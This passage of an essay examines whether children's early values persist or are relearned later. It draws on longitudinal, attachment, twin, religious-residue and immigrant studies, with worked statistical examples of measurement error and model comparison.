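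In the later sessions, the researchers tested kindness in several ways. At about ten and twelve, the children received eight nickels and could secretly put some in a can for needy children. As teenagers, they could take extra questionnaires home, fill them in and post them back as a favour. The researchers also asked the participants, their mothers and eventually their friends about helpfulness and sympathy.

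Spontaneous sharing in preschool predicted helpful behaviour and sympathy years later, in some cases into early adulthood. Sharing or helping on request generally did not, nor did helping that required little sacrifice. Eisenberg and colleagues had expected this difference, because a child who gives up a toy unasked probably cares about the other child, while one who hands it over on demand may just be unassertive. The result makes some uninteresting explanations less likely, such as sociable children simply having more chances to be kind at every age. If that were the reason, helping on request would probably predict later kindness too.

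This is the best evidence from these studies that something like a value can last from the preschool years to adulthood, and it spans the years in which Carey's conceptual changes take place. But the study had only 32 participants, so an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.66, and with many measures at many ages, some correlations will be large by chance. Later research supports continuity in at least the early years. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* found stable individual differences in prosocial behaviour between eighteen months and three years, and early prosocial behaviour predicted fewer callous and unemotional traits at seven. It also notes that relatively few researchers have studied such continuity.

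Eisenberg and colleagues list several reasons to expect these differences to last, including temperament, inherited differences in empathy, and parents who keep raising their children in the same way. Any of these could produce consistency even if the child retained no trace of the early value. The study also found that sympathy partly accounted for the link between early sharing and later kindness. This finding is equally consistent with an inborn feeling that produces kindness anew at each age and with a concern for others that the child acquired early and kept.

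### When the question changes its meaning

All of this assumes that a high score at seven means the same as a high score at eleven. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. In a simple version, a child's answer to one question is

answer = t + l·V + error,

where V is the strength of the value, t is the answer to expect from a child whose V is zero, and l is the amount by which the answer rises when V rises by one. The question is invariant across ages if t and l stay the same. If t changes, researchers can no longer compare averages, because children with the same value will give different answers at different ages. If l changes, the question has become a better or worse sign of the value.

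Suppose a researcher asks the girl at five and again at eleven how important it is to her not to hurt living things. At five, living things to her are cats, beetles and the wind. At eleven they include oaks and grass, so agreeing commits her to more, and she may agree less strongly even though she minds as much as ever about the cat. In that case t has fallen but V has not. The researcher can just as easily make the opposite mistake if the girl gives the same answer both times while the objects of her concern have changed, because the record will then show a stable value. Rank-order stability has the same problem, because children change their concepts at different ages. A girl whose concept changes early may drop below her friends for a year and return to her old position when they catch up.

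Researchers can test for invariance by fitting the same model to two groups and checking whether t and l agree. Cieciuch and Davidov did this in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, using two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and 1,204 people in Poland and Germany. The method can also compare ages, but it relies on how the answers to several questions relate to one another, so it can miss a change that affects them all. If every question about nature depends on the word "living", and the word changes its meaning, then all the answers may shift together. The relations between them would stay the same, so the test would not detect the problem, and researchers would mistake the change in meaning for a change in the value.

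Children's understanding of values, the survey's subject, appears to change at this age. In *Children's understanding of values as mental concepts*, Misgav, Chomsky and Daniel (2023) interviewed 299 children about their values at an average age of 7.25 years and again about eight months later. By the second interview, the children talked more about values as something in the mind. A child shown a picture of someone sharing biscuits may therefore think it is about biscuits at six and about kindness at ten.

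Daniel, Bardi and colleagues found that in many of their thirteen samples, achievement was closer to conservation than to power, its neighbour in Schwartz's theory. They suggest that schools reward obedience as well as good work, so children may not distinguish succeeding from doing as they are told. A boy might rank achievement high at eight because he wants to please his teacher, and at eighteen because he wants to beat his rivals.

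Children sort pictures or watch short animations, while adolescents fill in the written questionnaire, so a study that follows one person from seven to seventeen has to change instruments partway through. A drop in the correlation at that point may have nothing to do with values. Döring and colleagues gave their fifth-graders both the pictures and the written portraits, which allows a direct comparison, but only for children old enough to manage both.

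### Why not ask the adults?

Asking thirty-year-olds what they cared about as children is probably a poor substitute for following them from childhood, though it would be much cheaper. In an unusually direct test of such memories, researchers interviewed 73 mentally healthy fourteen-year-old boys in 1962 about their families, their parents' discipline, dating, religion and everyday activities. Thirty-four years later, they asked 67 of them what they remembered about the same subjects. Their memories were generally no more accurate than chance.

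These men were recalling their teens, and the questions were only partly about values, so the result may not apply exactly to values in early childhood. But there is little reason to think people remember their concerns at five better than their home life at fourteen. Adults may also fill gaps in their memory with what they feel now, so that a woman who loves animals reports that she always loved them. A study based on such reports would find persistence in people who had relearned the value, and even in people who first acquired it at twenty.

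### Controlling for later influences

A researcher with a good record of the early value might try to settle statistically whether it persisted or was learned again. In the linear model of the previous section, this means estimating a, the contribution of the early value V0 to the later value V1 when the later sources S are held fixed. But the researcher can hold fixed only their measurement of S, not S itself.

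Take the case in which nothing persists, with a = 0, b = 0.7 and r = 0.7. The early and later values then correlate at 0.49, all of it due to S. Now suppose the researcher measures S by a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5, so that half of the variation in the scores is noise. This multiplies every correlation with S by √0.5, or about 0.71. The measured teaching will correlate at about 0.495 with V0 and also with V1, instead of 0.7. For standardised variables, the coefficient of V0 is its correlation with V1, minus the product of the two correlations with the measured S, all divided by one minus the square of the correlation between V0 and the measured S:

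(0.49 − 0.495 × 0.495) / (1 − 0.495²) = 0.245 / 0.755 ≈ 0.32.

The true coefficient on the early value, V0, is zero. The same calculation gives measured teaching a coefficient of about 0.33, so the researcher would report that persistence and teaching matter about equally. This happens because the early value predicts how much teaching the child receives. When the questionnaire misses half of the variation in teaching, V0 captures some of the missing half, and its coefficient includes part of teaching's effect.

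| Reliability of the measure of S | False coefficient for V0 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |

A reliability of 0.5 is low but plausible. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues had Swiss teachers rate how supportive their pupils were in class, and the ratings' internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, was 0.63 at the first visit. Those teachers saw the children every week, so a questionnaire about six years of a mother's remarks about beetles might well be less reliable. A larger sample would not correct the false coefficient of 0.32 but would make it more precise. With a thousand children, it would lie more than ten standard errors from zero.

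Noise in the early measurement has the reverse effect. If only the early value matters (a = 0.49 and b = 0) and the researcher measures S perfectly but V0 with a reliability of 0.5, the coefficient for persistence falls from 0.49 to about 0.23. The coefficient for teaching rises from 0 to about 0.23, even though teaching has no effect in this case. Picture surveys of seven-year-olds are probably noisy enough for this to matter. Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues report that the surveys' internal consistency tends to be low, though they attribute part of that to the forced ranking.

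Researchers can correct for measurement error if they know how reliable their measures are, and several independent reports on the same mother would help them estimate that reliability. They can't correct this way for a source they never measured, such as a grandmother's teaching when the questionnaire covered only the parents.

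## Does the way stability fades with time reveal the cause?

Nobody can measure the influence of everyone who might have taught a child a value again. Psychologists who study attachment have tried an approach that doesn't require this. They question or observe the same people many times and look at how fast the correlation between two measurements falls as the time between them grows. If early experience leaves something permanent behind, the correlation should at some point stop falling.

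Attachment is the emotional bond between a child and her caregivers, and later between adult partners. It is not a value, so these studies are only indirect evidence about values. But attachment researchers have long asked whether an adult's security comes from infancy or from more recent relationships, which is close to the question about the girl and her concern for living things.

### A fading past and a lasting factor

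*Attachment Stability From Infancy to Adulthood* (Fraley, 2002) expresses two rival views as mathematical models. On the revisionist view, new experience modifies what a child learned early on and may eventually replace it. On the prototype view, early relationships also leave a lasting factor, the prototype, which influences attachment for the rest of life. *Stability of Attachment Style in Adolescence* (Jones, Fraley and colleagues, 2018) describes the prototype as a mixture of wordless representations, habits of processing information, behavioural strategies and bodily regulation. If values had prototypes like this, they might survive a conceptual change quite easily, because they would contain few concepts.

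In the revisionist model, a child's state this year is *a* times her state last year, plus new influences unrelated to anything earlier. Only the fraction *a* of any early difference between children remains after one year, and *a* × *a* remains after two. Over k years,

correlation = a^k,

which falls towards zero. In the prototype model, a share c of the variation between children comes from a factor that never changes, and the rest drifts as before. The constant part contributes c however long the interval, so

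correlation = c + (1 − c)·a^k,

which levels off at c. The table uses a = 0.8 and c = 0.4.

| Years between measurements | Revisionist model | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

A study with only two waves of measurement gives a single correlation, and both models can match it. If the correlation is 0.60 over five years, the prototype model fits with the numbers above, and the revisionist model fits with an *a* of about 0.90. The predictions differ only for longer intervals. The revisionist model predicts 0.36 after ten years and 0.13 after twenty, while the prototype model predicts 0.46 and 0.41.

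A third wave helps tell the models apart only if it comes late enough. With yearly visits, the prototype model in the table gives a stability of 0.88 over one year and 0.78 over two. A revisionist model that also gives 0.88 over one year gives 0.77 over two, a difference too small for a study of a few hundred children to detect.

### From infancy to twenty

Fraley fitted both models to the combined results of earlier longitudinal studies. Attachment security was moderately stable over the first nineteen years of life, and the prototype model fitted better.

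Waters and colleagues covered a similar span with a single group of people in *Attachment security in infancy and early adulthood* (2000). Sixty infants went through the Strange Situation at twelve months, a procedure in which the mother briefly leaves the child and returns while researchers watch the child's reaction. Twenty years later, interviewers who did not know the infant results questioned fifty of them about attachment. Of these, 72 per cent fell into the same class, secure or insecure, as in infancy, which is 44 per cent of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

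This study had only two waves, so its data alone can't show which model is right. But if we treat the agreement as a correlation of 0.44, a purely revisionist process would produce it only if the correlation from each year to the next were about 0.96. Yearly correlations in attachment questionnaires are far lower, which favours the prototype model. The comparison is rough, because results from attachment questionnaires and interviews correlate only weakly.

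Jones and colleagues surveyed adolescents in five yearly waves, starting with 176 who were fourteen on average. The adolescents rated statements about their close relationships, which gave one score for avoidance (discomfort with closeness) and one for anxiety (fear of rejection). The table shows how first-wave scores correlated with later scores.

| Years after first wave | Avoidance | Anxiety |
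|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Jones and colleagues found that the prototype model fitted significantly better for both scores. The numbers for anxiety seem to level off, but those for avoidance are still falling after four years. A revisionist process with noisy measurement would produce almost the same avoidance numbers. With an *a* of 0.79 and a reliability of 0.76, the revisionist model gives 0.79 × 0.76 = 0.60 after one year, then 0.47, 0.37 and 0.30 after two, three and four years. That reliability is plausible, since the questionnaire's internal consistency among the adolescents ranged from 0.63 to 0.76.

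The pattern is clearer in the adolescents' mothers, whose avoidance at the first wave correlated at 0.72, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.71 with their avoidance at the next four waves, so its stability didn't fade over four years. The prototype model also predicts lower stability in adolescents than in adults, and the study found this. Part of that gap may be due to the questionnaires, because the parents answered 36 questions and the adolescents only 12.

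*An empirical test of prototype and revisionist models of attachment stability* (2021) followed 157 younger children, starting at about age eleven, through five waves over six years. It measured attachment with a questionnaire and with the stories children tell about attachment. The prototype model fitted best on both measures, so the result is less likely to come merely from how children habitually answer questionnaires.

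Still, a lasting factor in adolescents or adults need not date from infancy. In *Patterns of Stability in Adult Attachment*, Vicary, Fraley and colleagues (2011) studied 203 adults daily for thirty days and another 388 weekly for a year. The prototype model also fitted best there. Over thirty days, almost anything about a person's life could be the lasting factor, including a marriage that began the year before.

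### Do adults change their minds?

The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied a similar test to what American adults think and do. Their data come from the General Social Survey, which questioned the same people three times at intervals of about two years. They compare an active updating model, in which changes of opinion last, with a settled dispositions model, in which people depart from a fixed baseline and return to it. For each survey question, they predict a person's third answer from the first two:

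y3 = α + β·[φ·y2 + (1 − φ)·y1].

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the second. If people update, the second answer already includes whatever still matters from the first, and φ moves towards 1. If people have a settled disposition, the first two answers indicate it equally well, and φ is 0.5.

One question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all these changes were temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129, would still give the new answer at the third interview. In fact 147 did, so there is evidence of lasting change in only about eighteen people, less than one per cent of the sample.

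Of the 183 questions and scales that Kiley and Vaisey tested, about 40 per cent showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed little. The exceptions included gay rights, which the public was debating intensely at the time, and gun ownership, where a change lasts because a gun stays in the house. On some questions, such as whether people consider themselves liberal or conservative, only respondents aged thirty or younger showed lasting change.

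Noise is again a problem, because random errors in the answers push φ towards 0.5. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, therefore compared a wider set of models, including some that combine updating with a stable factor. They analysed each question in each panel separately, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and updating in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. They acknowledge that their stable factor also contains any constant bias in a person's answers. For example, someone who agrees with every statement would appear to have settled opinions.

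Later work disputes how much follows from this. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that short panels suggest lasting change is rare, while longer ones have found change after major life transitions. Lersch analyses six long-running panels with a model that allows for both an early imprint and later change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* objects to testing competing models against each other, because this establishes whether people change but not how much.

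Neither side's data include young children. The General Social Survey interviews only people aged eighteen and over, so an opinion that looks settled in its data might have formed at five or at seventeen.

### A source that never changes

Even a perfectly measured curve that levels off at 0.4 would not settle whether the girl's value persisted or she learned it again. It would show that something lasts, but that could be her mother, who might keep teaching her the value.

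Suppose that the girl's early value leaves no trace, and that she builds her concern anew each year from her mother's teaching, S, which never changes. Her concern in any year is then b·S plus temporary influences, such as a friend who keeps rabbits. These also last a while, and their correlation over k years is a^k. With all scores standardised as before, the correlation between her concern in one year and k years later is

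correlation = b² + (1 − b²)·a^k.

This is the prototype formula with b² in place of c. If b² is 0.4, it predicts the same numbers as the prototype model at every interval, so no number of further visits could distinguish the two. The calculation works equally well if S is a religious community or the child's genotype, as long as S stays the same for each child and differs between children. Jones and colleagues conclude only that a good fit points to a constant source of variance in the period they studied.

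A correlation that falls to zero is just as ambiguous. In the revisionist model, the early value leaves a state behind that later experience gradually dilutes. But the same curve would appear if nothing carried over and the source of the value gradually changed, for instance because the family slowly lost interest in animals.

| What produces the later value | Correlation falls towards zero | Correlation levels off |
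|---|---|---|
| Trace of the early value | Experience gradually overwrites the trace | The trace lasts |
| Relearning from a source | The source gradually changes | The source stays the same |

Researchers can try to rule out constant sources one at a time. Vicary and colleagues did this for the Big Five, five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure. The traits levelled off much as attachment did, but they did not account for its stability. Many other constant sources could still explain it.

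We can also look at families in which the source probably changed. In the twenty-year study, 8 of the 18 people whose mothers reported a serious event, such as a parent's death or a divorce, had changed class, compared with 7 of the other 32. We would expect this difference if a steady home had been maintaining their security, but also if the events had overwritten a trace.

The studies with five waves don't settle the question either. Jones and colleagues found that the lasting factor had less influence on avoidance in families with more conflict, and less influence on anxiety after a separation or divorce. The study of 157 younger children found the reverse. Parent-child conflict and divorce both strengthened the factor's influence. Studying people whose surroundings changed much more completely, such as migrants, would be a better test.

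### Dividing continuity between genes and homes

Comparing twins can separate some of the constant sources. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variation between people. If both kinds of twins share their homes to the same degree, any extra similarity between identical twins must be due to genes. In the simplest version of the method, the genetic share of the differences between children is twice the gap between the two twin correlations. Any remaining similarity is due to the shared environment, such as the parents and the neighbourhood. Differences between identical twins are due to measurement error and the non-shared environment, meaning experiences that only one twin had.

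Researchers divide continuity in the same way by correlating one twin's score at an early age with the other's at a later age. Suppose children's kindness at four correlates at 0.50 with their own kindness at seven, at 0.40 with an identical twin's kindness at seven, and at 0.25 with a fraternal twin's. Genes then account for 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30 of the 0.50. The shared environment accounts for 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and the remaining 0.10 comes from experiences the twins didn't share.

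*Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (Knafo and Plomin, 2006) used such methods with 9,424 pairs of twins, whose parents rated their prosocial behaviour at two, three, four and seven. Genes accounted for both continuity and change, while the non-shared environment contributed mainly to change. The shared environment had a large influence at two but very little at seven, and teachers' ratings at seven largely confirmed this.

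Studies of values are smaller, and most measure values only once, so they can't separate the sources of continuity. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, gave the picture survey to 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. They also describe what was then the only longitudinal twin study of values, which measured religious values in adolescence and again in young adulthood. The table compares these results with those of Knafo and Plomin. The non-shared environment and error account for the remainder in each row.

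| What the study measured | Age | Genes | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour (parents' ratings) | 2 | 32% | 47% |
| Prosocial behaviour (parents' ratings) | 7 | 61% | 3% |
| Self-transcendence | 7 | 29% | 0% |
| Self-enhancement | 7 | 47% | 0% |
| Conservation | 7 | 31% | 0% |
| Openness to change | 7 | 0% | 19% |
| Religious values | Adolescence | 29% | 44% |
| Religious values | Young adulthood | 41% | 37% |

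*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, found similar results. Significant genetic shares ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, and the shared environment generally had weaker effects. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, added the parents' values to the data from 399 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven. Children resembled their parents mainly because they shared genes with them.

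So a mother's unchanging teaching is probably not the main reason some seven-year-olds remain kinder than others. Such teaching may matter more for religious values, on which the home still had a large effect in young adulthood. Even for kindness, these studies cannot rule out an effect of teaching that is much the same in every family.

### Why a genetic share does not settle it

Suppose a twin study found that genes account for most of the continuity in children's concern for living things. The girl's genes may make her easily upset by an animal's cry, but she could still have formed her concern once and kept it, or formed it again at each age. Her identical twin would resemble her across the years in either case, so genes could account for an equally large share of the continuity.

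What twin studies count as genetic may even include the effects of teaching. Kandler and colleagues explain that children can prompt their parents to respond in ways that suit the children's inherited dispositions. Parents who buy a girl animal books because of her inborn fondness for animals will probably buy them for her identical twin too, but perhaps fewer for a fraternal twin. The method then counts the books' effect as genetic, although the girl may have relearned her concern for animals from them.

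The non-shared part of continuity, which comes from experiences only one twin had, is more informative. Say one twin nursed an injured bird at four while her identical sister was ill in bed, and she came to care more about animals as a result. If her concern persists as a trace, this difference between the sisters should persist too. If her concern instead arises anew from inborn feelings, the difference should disappear, because the sisters have the same genes. So if values persist as traces, non-shared experiences should contribute to continuity.

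Knafo and Plomin found that experiences twins don't share contributed mainly to change. *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* found the same. Researchers watched how 409 pairs of twins, between 14 and 36 months old, reacted when their mothers or an examiner pretended to be in pain. The shared environment contributed to stability, and genes contributed to both stability and change.

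This is some evidence against traces as the main cause of continuity in early kindness, but it is weak. Measurement error counts as non-shared environment, and because it differs from one visit to the next, it always looks like change. If parents' ratings contain a lot of error, it could easily hide a real contribution from the bird. Most of the measurements were also taken before children reached seven or eight, the age at which Carey thinks the concept of life changes.

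## What can comparing different people at one time show?

Following children for decades is slow, and families drop out. Interviewing children of different ages in the same week, as Villarroel did in the Basque Country, is much quicker. But comparing age groups has two faults, which other comparisons only partly avoid.

### Age groups

In a single survey, people of the same age also belong to the same birth cohort. A difference between age groups may therefore come from growing older or from having grown up at a different time.

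Comparing age groups in a single year can make a difference between generations look like an effect of ageing. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years. The importance individuals placed on hedonism hardly changed in that time, but millennials valued it more than any older generation did, so a survey in one year would wrongly suggest that people care less about pleasure as they age. Generation and ageing both seem to have affected stimulation, which younger generations valued more and most people came to value less as they aged.

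Even long studies do not separate age from cohort cleanly. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) analysed 10,860 members of the same panel, including people who had missed some surveys, and found few differences between cohorts. They add that no existing method can fully separate the effects of ageing and cohort from those of events that affect everyone at once, such as the pandemic.

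Cohort matters less when the children were born only a few years apart. The other fault, that an average can stay level while every individual changes, is more serious. Suppose every child loses concern for living things for six months, starting at a random point between the ages of six and ten. Those four years contain 48 months, so at any age from six and a half to ten, 6/48 of the children, or 12.5 per cent, lack the value. A researcher who tests sixty children at each age would find that about 52 or 53 of them care at seven, at eight and at nine, so the graph would be nearly flat even though every child loses the value for a time.

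The same graph would result if one child in eight never cared and the others never stopped. So Villarroel's nearly level results across age groups can't rule out six-month gaps. Yearly visits to the same children would detect half of them.

### Children of the same age with different concepts

The gaps in this example come at random times. If a value instead lapses because a concept breaks down, researchers can look for the gap by sorting children by how they understand that concept rather than by age. They could ask 300 seven-year-olds about the oak, the wind and what bodies need. Carey thinks many children are changing their idea of life at that age. Some children will call the wind alive but not the oak, some will answer as adults do, and some will contradict themselves. A separate test, which avoids the word "alive", would measure how much each child minds harm to animals and plants.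 Since all the children are seven, neither age nor birth cohort can explain a difference between the groups.

The table gives three possible results, as the share of children in each group who care.

| Old concept | Contradictory answers | New concept | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | The value does not lapse, or lapses too briefly to notice |
| 80% | 40% | 80% | The value lapses during the change and comes back |
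| 80% | 40% | 40% | The value lapses and has not yet come back |

The first result would also appear if the concern never depended on the concept, as Villarroel's findings suggest. The second would show where the gap is, but not whether the recovery came from a surviving trace or from new teaching.

A more practical difficulty is that children who acquire the new concept early probably differ from their classmates in other ways. They may know more words, have a pet, or have parents who talk a lot about nature, and such talk could teach both the concept and the concern. Suppose that half of the families talk about nature. In those families, 70 per cent of the seven-year-olds have the new concept and 80 per cent care about living things. In the others, the figures are 30 and 50 per cent. Within each kind of family, the concept makes no difference to the concern. But 70 per cent of the children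 with the new concept come from talkative families, so the share of them who care is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%,

compared with 59 per cent of the children without it. The comparison would show a gap of twelve points that the concept did nothing to produce. Worse, if acquiring the concept really did cost children twelve points of concern, the two groups would come out equal and the loss would be invisible. Researchers can match the children on vocabulary and family background, though only for differences they have thought of measuring. Teaching the concept to a randomly chosen half of the children would avoid the problem.

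### The same present and a different past

Another approach compares people who now live in similar surroundings and think in similar concepts but have different pasts. If their pasts have no lasting effect, they should have the same values. Psychologists have used this reasoning to test whether adopted children retain anything of a first language they no longer hear.

In the linear model used earlier, the average difference between two groups in the later value V1 depends on how far they differ in the early value V0 and in the later sources S:

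difference in V1 = a × (difference in V0) + b × (difference in S).

If the later sources are the same for both groups, the last term is zero and any remaining difference must come from the early value. But people with different pasts usually still have different parents, different friends and partly different genes, all of which belong in S.

### Former believers

Loss of faith is the closest thing to an ontological crisis that psychologists have studied in large samples. *Religious residue* (2021), by Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, compares people who are religious, people who used to be and people who never were. They report that former believers differed from both other groups and call what remains of the old religion a residue.

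*People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes the three studies behind this claim. In the first, about three thousand people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong rated their own helpfulness and answered questions about their social values. Current believers scored highest, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious. In the second, 1,626 people could give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children, and their donations followed the same order. They could also volunteer five to fifteen minutes for an extra survey, and among those who did, current believers offered more time than either of the other groups.

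Young's objection is that the participants first answered questions about their religion, which may have reminded former believers how believers are supposed to behave. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely to matter, because the participants answered many other questions too.

The third study followed New Zealanders from 2009 to 2017. Volunteers who left religion in a given year were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. But most volunteers, religious or not, probably continue from one year to the next. A better test would check whether volunteers who left religion were more likely to stop than those who kept their faith.

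Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, used Schwartz's values and longitudinal data that followed participants from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties, according to The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*. Those who had left a religion cared less about security, conformity and tradition than those who stayed, but more than those who had never belonged. Former members and people who had never belonged did not differ to a statistically significant degree in benevolence. Religious participants did not value universalism more than the others in the first place, so this research offers little evidence about a concern like the girl's for living things.

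*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) reports a similar order for moral foundations, which include care, loyalty and purity. It also suggests that the residue fades with time. As with attachment, this could be because what former believers learned earlier weakens, or because they may gradually lose touch with religious people who would reinforce it.

Other results are less favourable to the idea. Guthrie and Van Tongeren (2026) found no significant differences between the three groups in cooperative moral values among 1,304 American adults. Todd, Watanabe and Blackburn (2026), in *Examining the Religious Residue Among Racial-Ethnically Diverse Sexual Minorities*, found little sign of the usual order in religious beliefs and behaviour among 2,967 people.

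### Why former believers may come out in between

People who leave a religion may already have differed from those who stay, long before they left. If they never cared much about tradition, they would score between current believers and people who were never religious, even if their values had not changed. Guthrie and Van Tongeren found that only 20 per cent of the former believers in their study said they had once been deeply committed. Former believers may also differ from people who were never religious for reasons unrelated to belief. Parents who value conformity may be more likely to join a church, and their children could inherit that leaning and keep it after leaving the church.

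The longitudinal data help only partly, because people choose whether to join or leave a religion. *'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021) reports that people who had joined a religion valued security even more than lifelong members did. Schwadel told Gayman that the study could not establish whether converts had learned to value security from their new group or had joined because they already valued it.

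Former believers may also still have religious families and friends. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren (2022) found that former believers were willing to pay more for religious products than people who had never been religious, and that taking part in rituals and spending time with religious people helped to account for the difference. Willingness to buy a religious product is not a value in the sense used here, but former believers who still attend services with their parents could relearn their old values from their surroundings.

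Politics is a partial counterexample. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combined eight samples with 11,017 people and found no residue of conservative politics. One sample appears to be the same 2,071 young Americans who had shown a residue in their moral foundations. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, explains that in another sample the change in religion tended to come before the change in politics. If religious relatives were simply restoring whatever former believers used to care about, we would expect them to restore conservative politics too. This is some evidence against contact as the whole explanation, although relatives may teach respect for tradition every day and rarely talk about politics.

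Many former members still believe, which is the most serious problem for the question of conceptual change. In the John Templeton Foundation's *Here’s how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, Van Tongeren points out that some Americans left evangelical Christianity but privately still believed in God. Pew Research Center (2024) reports that most religiously unaffiliated Americans believe in God or another higher power. Gayman (2026), in *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans*, reports that 35 per cent believe in God, 28 per cent believe in a higher power, and only 16 per cent are atheists. Unaffiliated Americans who believe in God resemble religious Americans in many policy preferences.

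Belief also tends to change in small steps. *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* found that British parents moved between "yes" and "not sure" about God much more often than between "yes" and "no".

A mixed group of former members could produce an apparent residue without anyone keeping a value through a change of belief. Say that believers average 60 points on tradition and people who have never believed average 40. If 35 per cent of former members still believe in God and score 60, while the rest score 40, the average for former members is

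0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 47.

The average for former members falls between the other two averages, although the former members who still believe score exactly like believers and the rest score exactly like people who never believed. Researchers would need to look separately at people who once believed firmly and now firmly do not.

### Immigrants

Leaving a country changes a person's surroundings more thoroughly than leaving a church. *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (Luttmer and Singhal, 2011) uses data on 6,249 adult immigrants in 32 mostly European countries, who rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income. The study compares immigrants who lived in the same country but came from different ones, adjusting for income, education, employment and other characteristics.

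When average support for redistribution was one point higher in one birth country than in another, immigrants from the first were 0.34 points more in favour than immigrants from the second. This number would be 0 if the birth country had no effect, and 1 if immigrants on average kept the whole difference. The table shows how it varies.

| Group | Effect of a one-point difference in birth country |
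|---|---|
| All immigrants | 0.34 |
| In the new country for up to 20 years | 0.48 |
| In the new country for more than 20 years | 0.26 |
| Few compatriots in the new country | 0.19 |
| Many compatriots in the new country | 0.68 |
| Children of immigrants (parents' birth country) | 0.23 |

Selection could distort these numbers, but one obvious kind would make the effect look smaller than it is. If people move to countries whose policies they like, immigrants in each country will resemble one another wherever they were born. Economic differences between groups of migrants are a greater worry. When Luttmer and Singhal increased the number of control variables from 96 to 459, the effect fell only to 0.29, though they acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. Immigrants from countries that favour redistribution were also more likely to vote for parties whose supporters favour it, so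 the effect is not just a habit of answering surveys in a certain way.

Continued contact is harder to rule out, because the effect is more than three times as large where immigrants have many compatriots. Compatriots may keep teaching one another the values of the old country, or people who hold those values firmly may prefer to move where others share them. The effect for immigrants with few compatriots, 0.19, is therefore a better estimate of the effect a trace might have by itself. Even that is probably too high, because many immigrants still have parents or a spouse from the same country.

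Immigrants' children who were born in the new country had no early life in the old one that could have shaped them. Yet the effect is about two-thirds as large for them as for the immigrants themselves. They presumably got it from their parents, by teaching or inheritance, and a person who migrates with her family still has those same sources after the move.

The decline after twenty years comes from comparing different people, so it may not mean that the effect fades within each person. Immigrants who arrived long ago left under different circumstances from recent arrivals, and views in their birth countries may have changed since. Luttmer and Singhal measured those views recently, not when the immigrants left, and this gap alone could make the effect look weaker for earlier arrivals.

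Migration also tests only half of the question about the girl. Someone who moves from Portugal to Luxembourg gets new neighbours, a new government and perhaps a new language, but doesn't need a new concept of income or government. The results can therefore show whether a preference lasts after someone moves away from some of the people who taught it, but they provide little evidence about whether it would survive a change in the concepts it is based on.

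### East Germans after reunification

Germany was divided from 1945 to 1990 for reasons unrelated to what Germans on either side wanted. The West's political and economic system then replaced the East's, so East Germans came under a different state without moving. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) asked whether life under communism had a lasting effect on people's preferences. They used Germans' survey answers from 1997 and 2002 about who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care.

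Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that in 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to give this responsibility to the state. The gap narrowed over the next five years. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, most of the gaps had barely narrowed further. Young people born to eastern parents after reunification also leaned more towards the state, although they had never lived under communism.

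Selection could explain this too, because around three million people moved from East to West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who disliked state control were the most likely to leave, the people who remained would favour the state even if communism had changed nobody's mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that preferences due only to selection should have stayed fixed after reunification, but many individuals shifted towards western views. This shows that the preferences could change, but selection may still account for part of the original gap.

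Present circumstances explain another part of the difference. The East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country, and these two facts accounted for about a quarter of the difference. Most East Germans also still lived among people with the same history, who could reinforce one another's views. The 7 per cent who had moved west still favoured the state more than West Germans did, but those who had stayed were at least twice as far from the western average. Either the movers had adapted to their new neighbours or they had been different before they moved.

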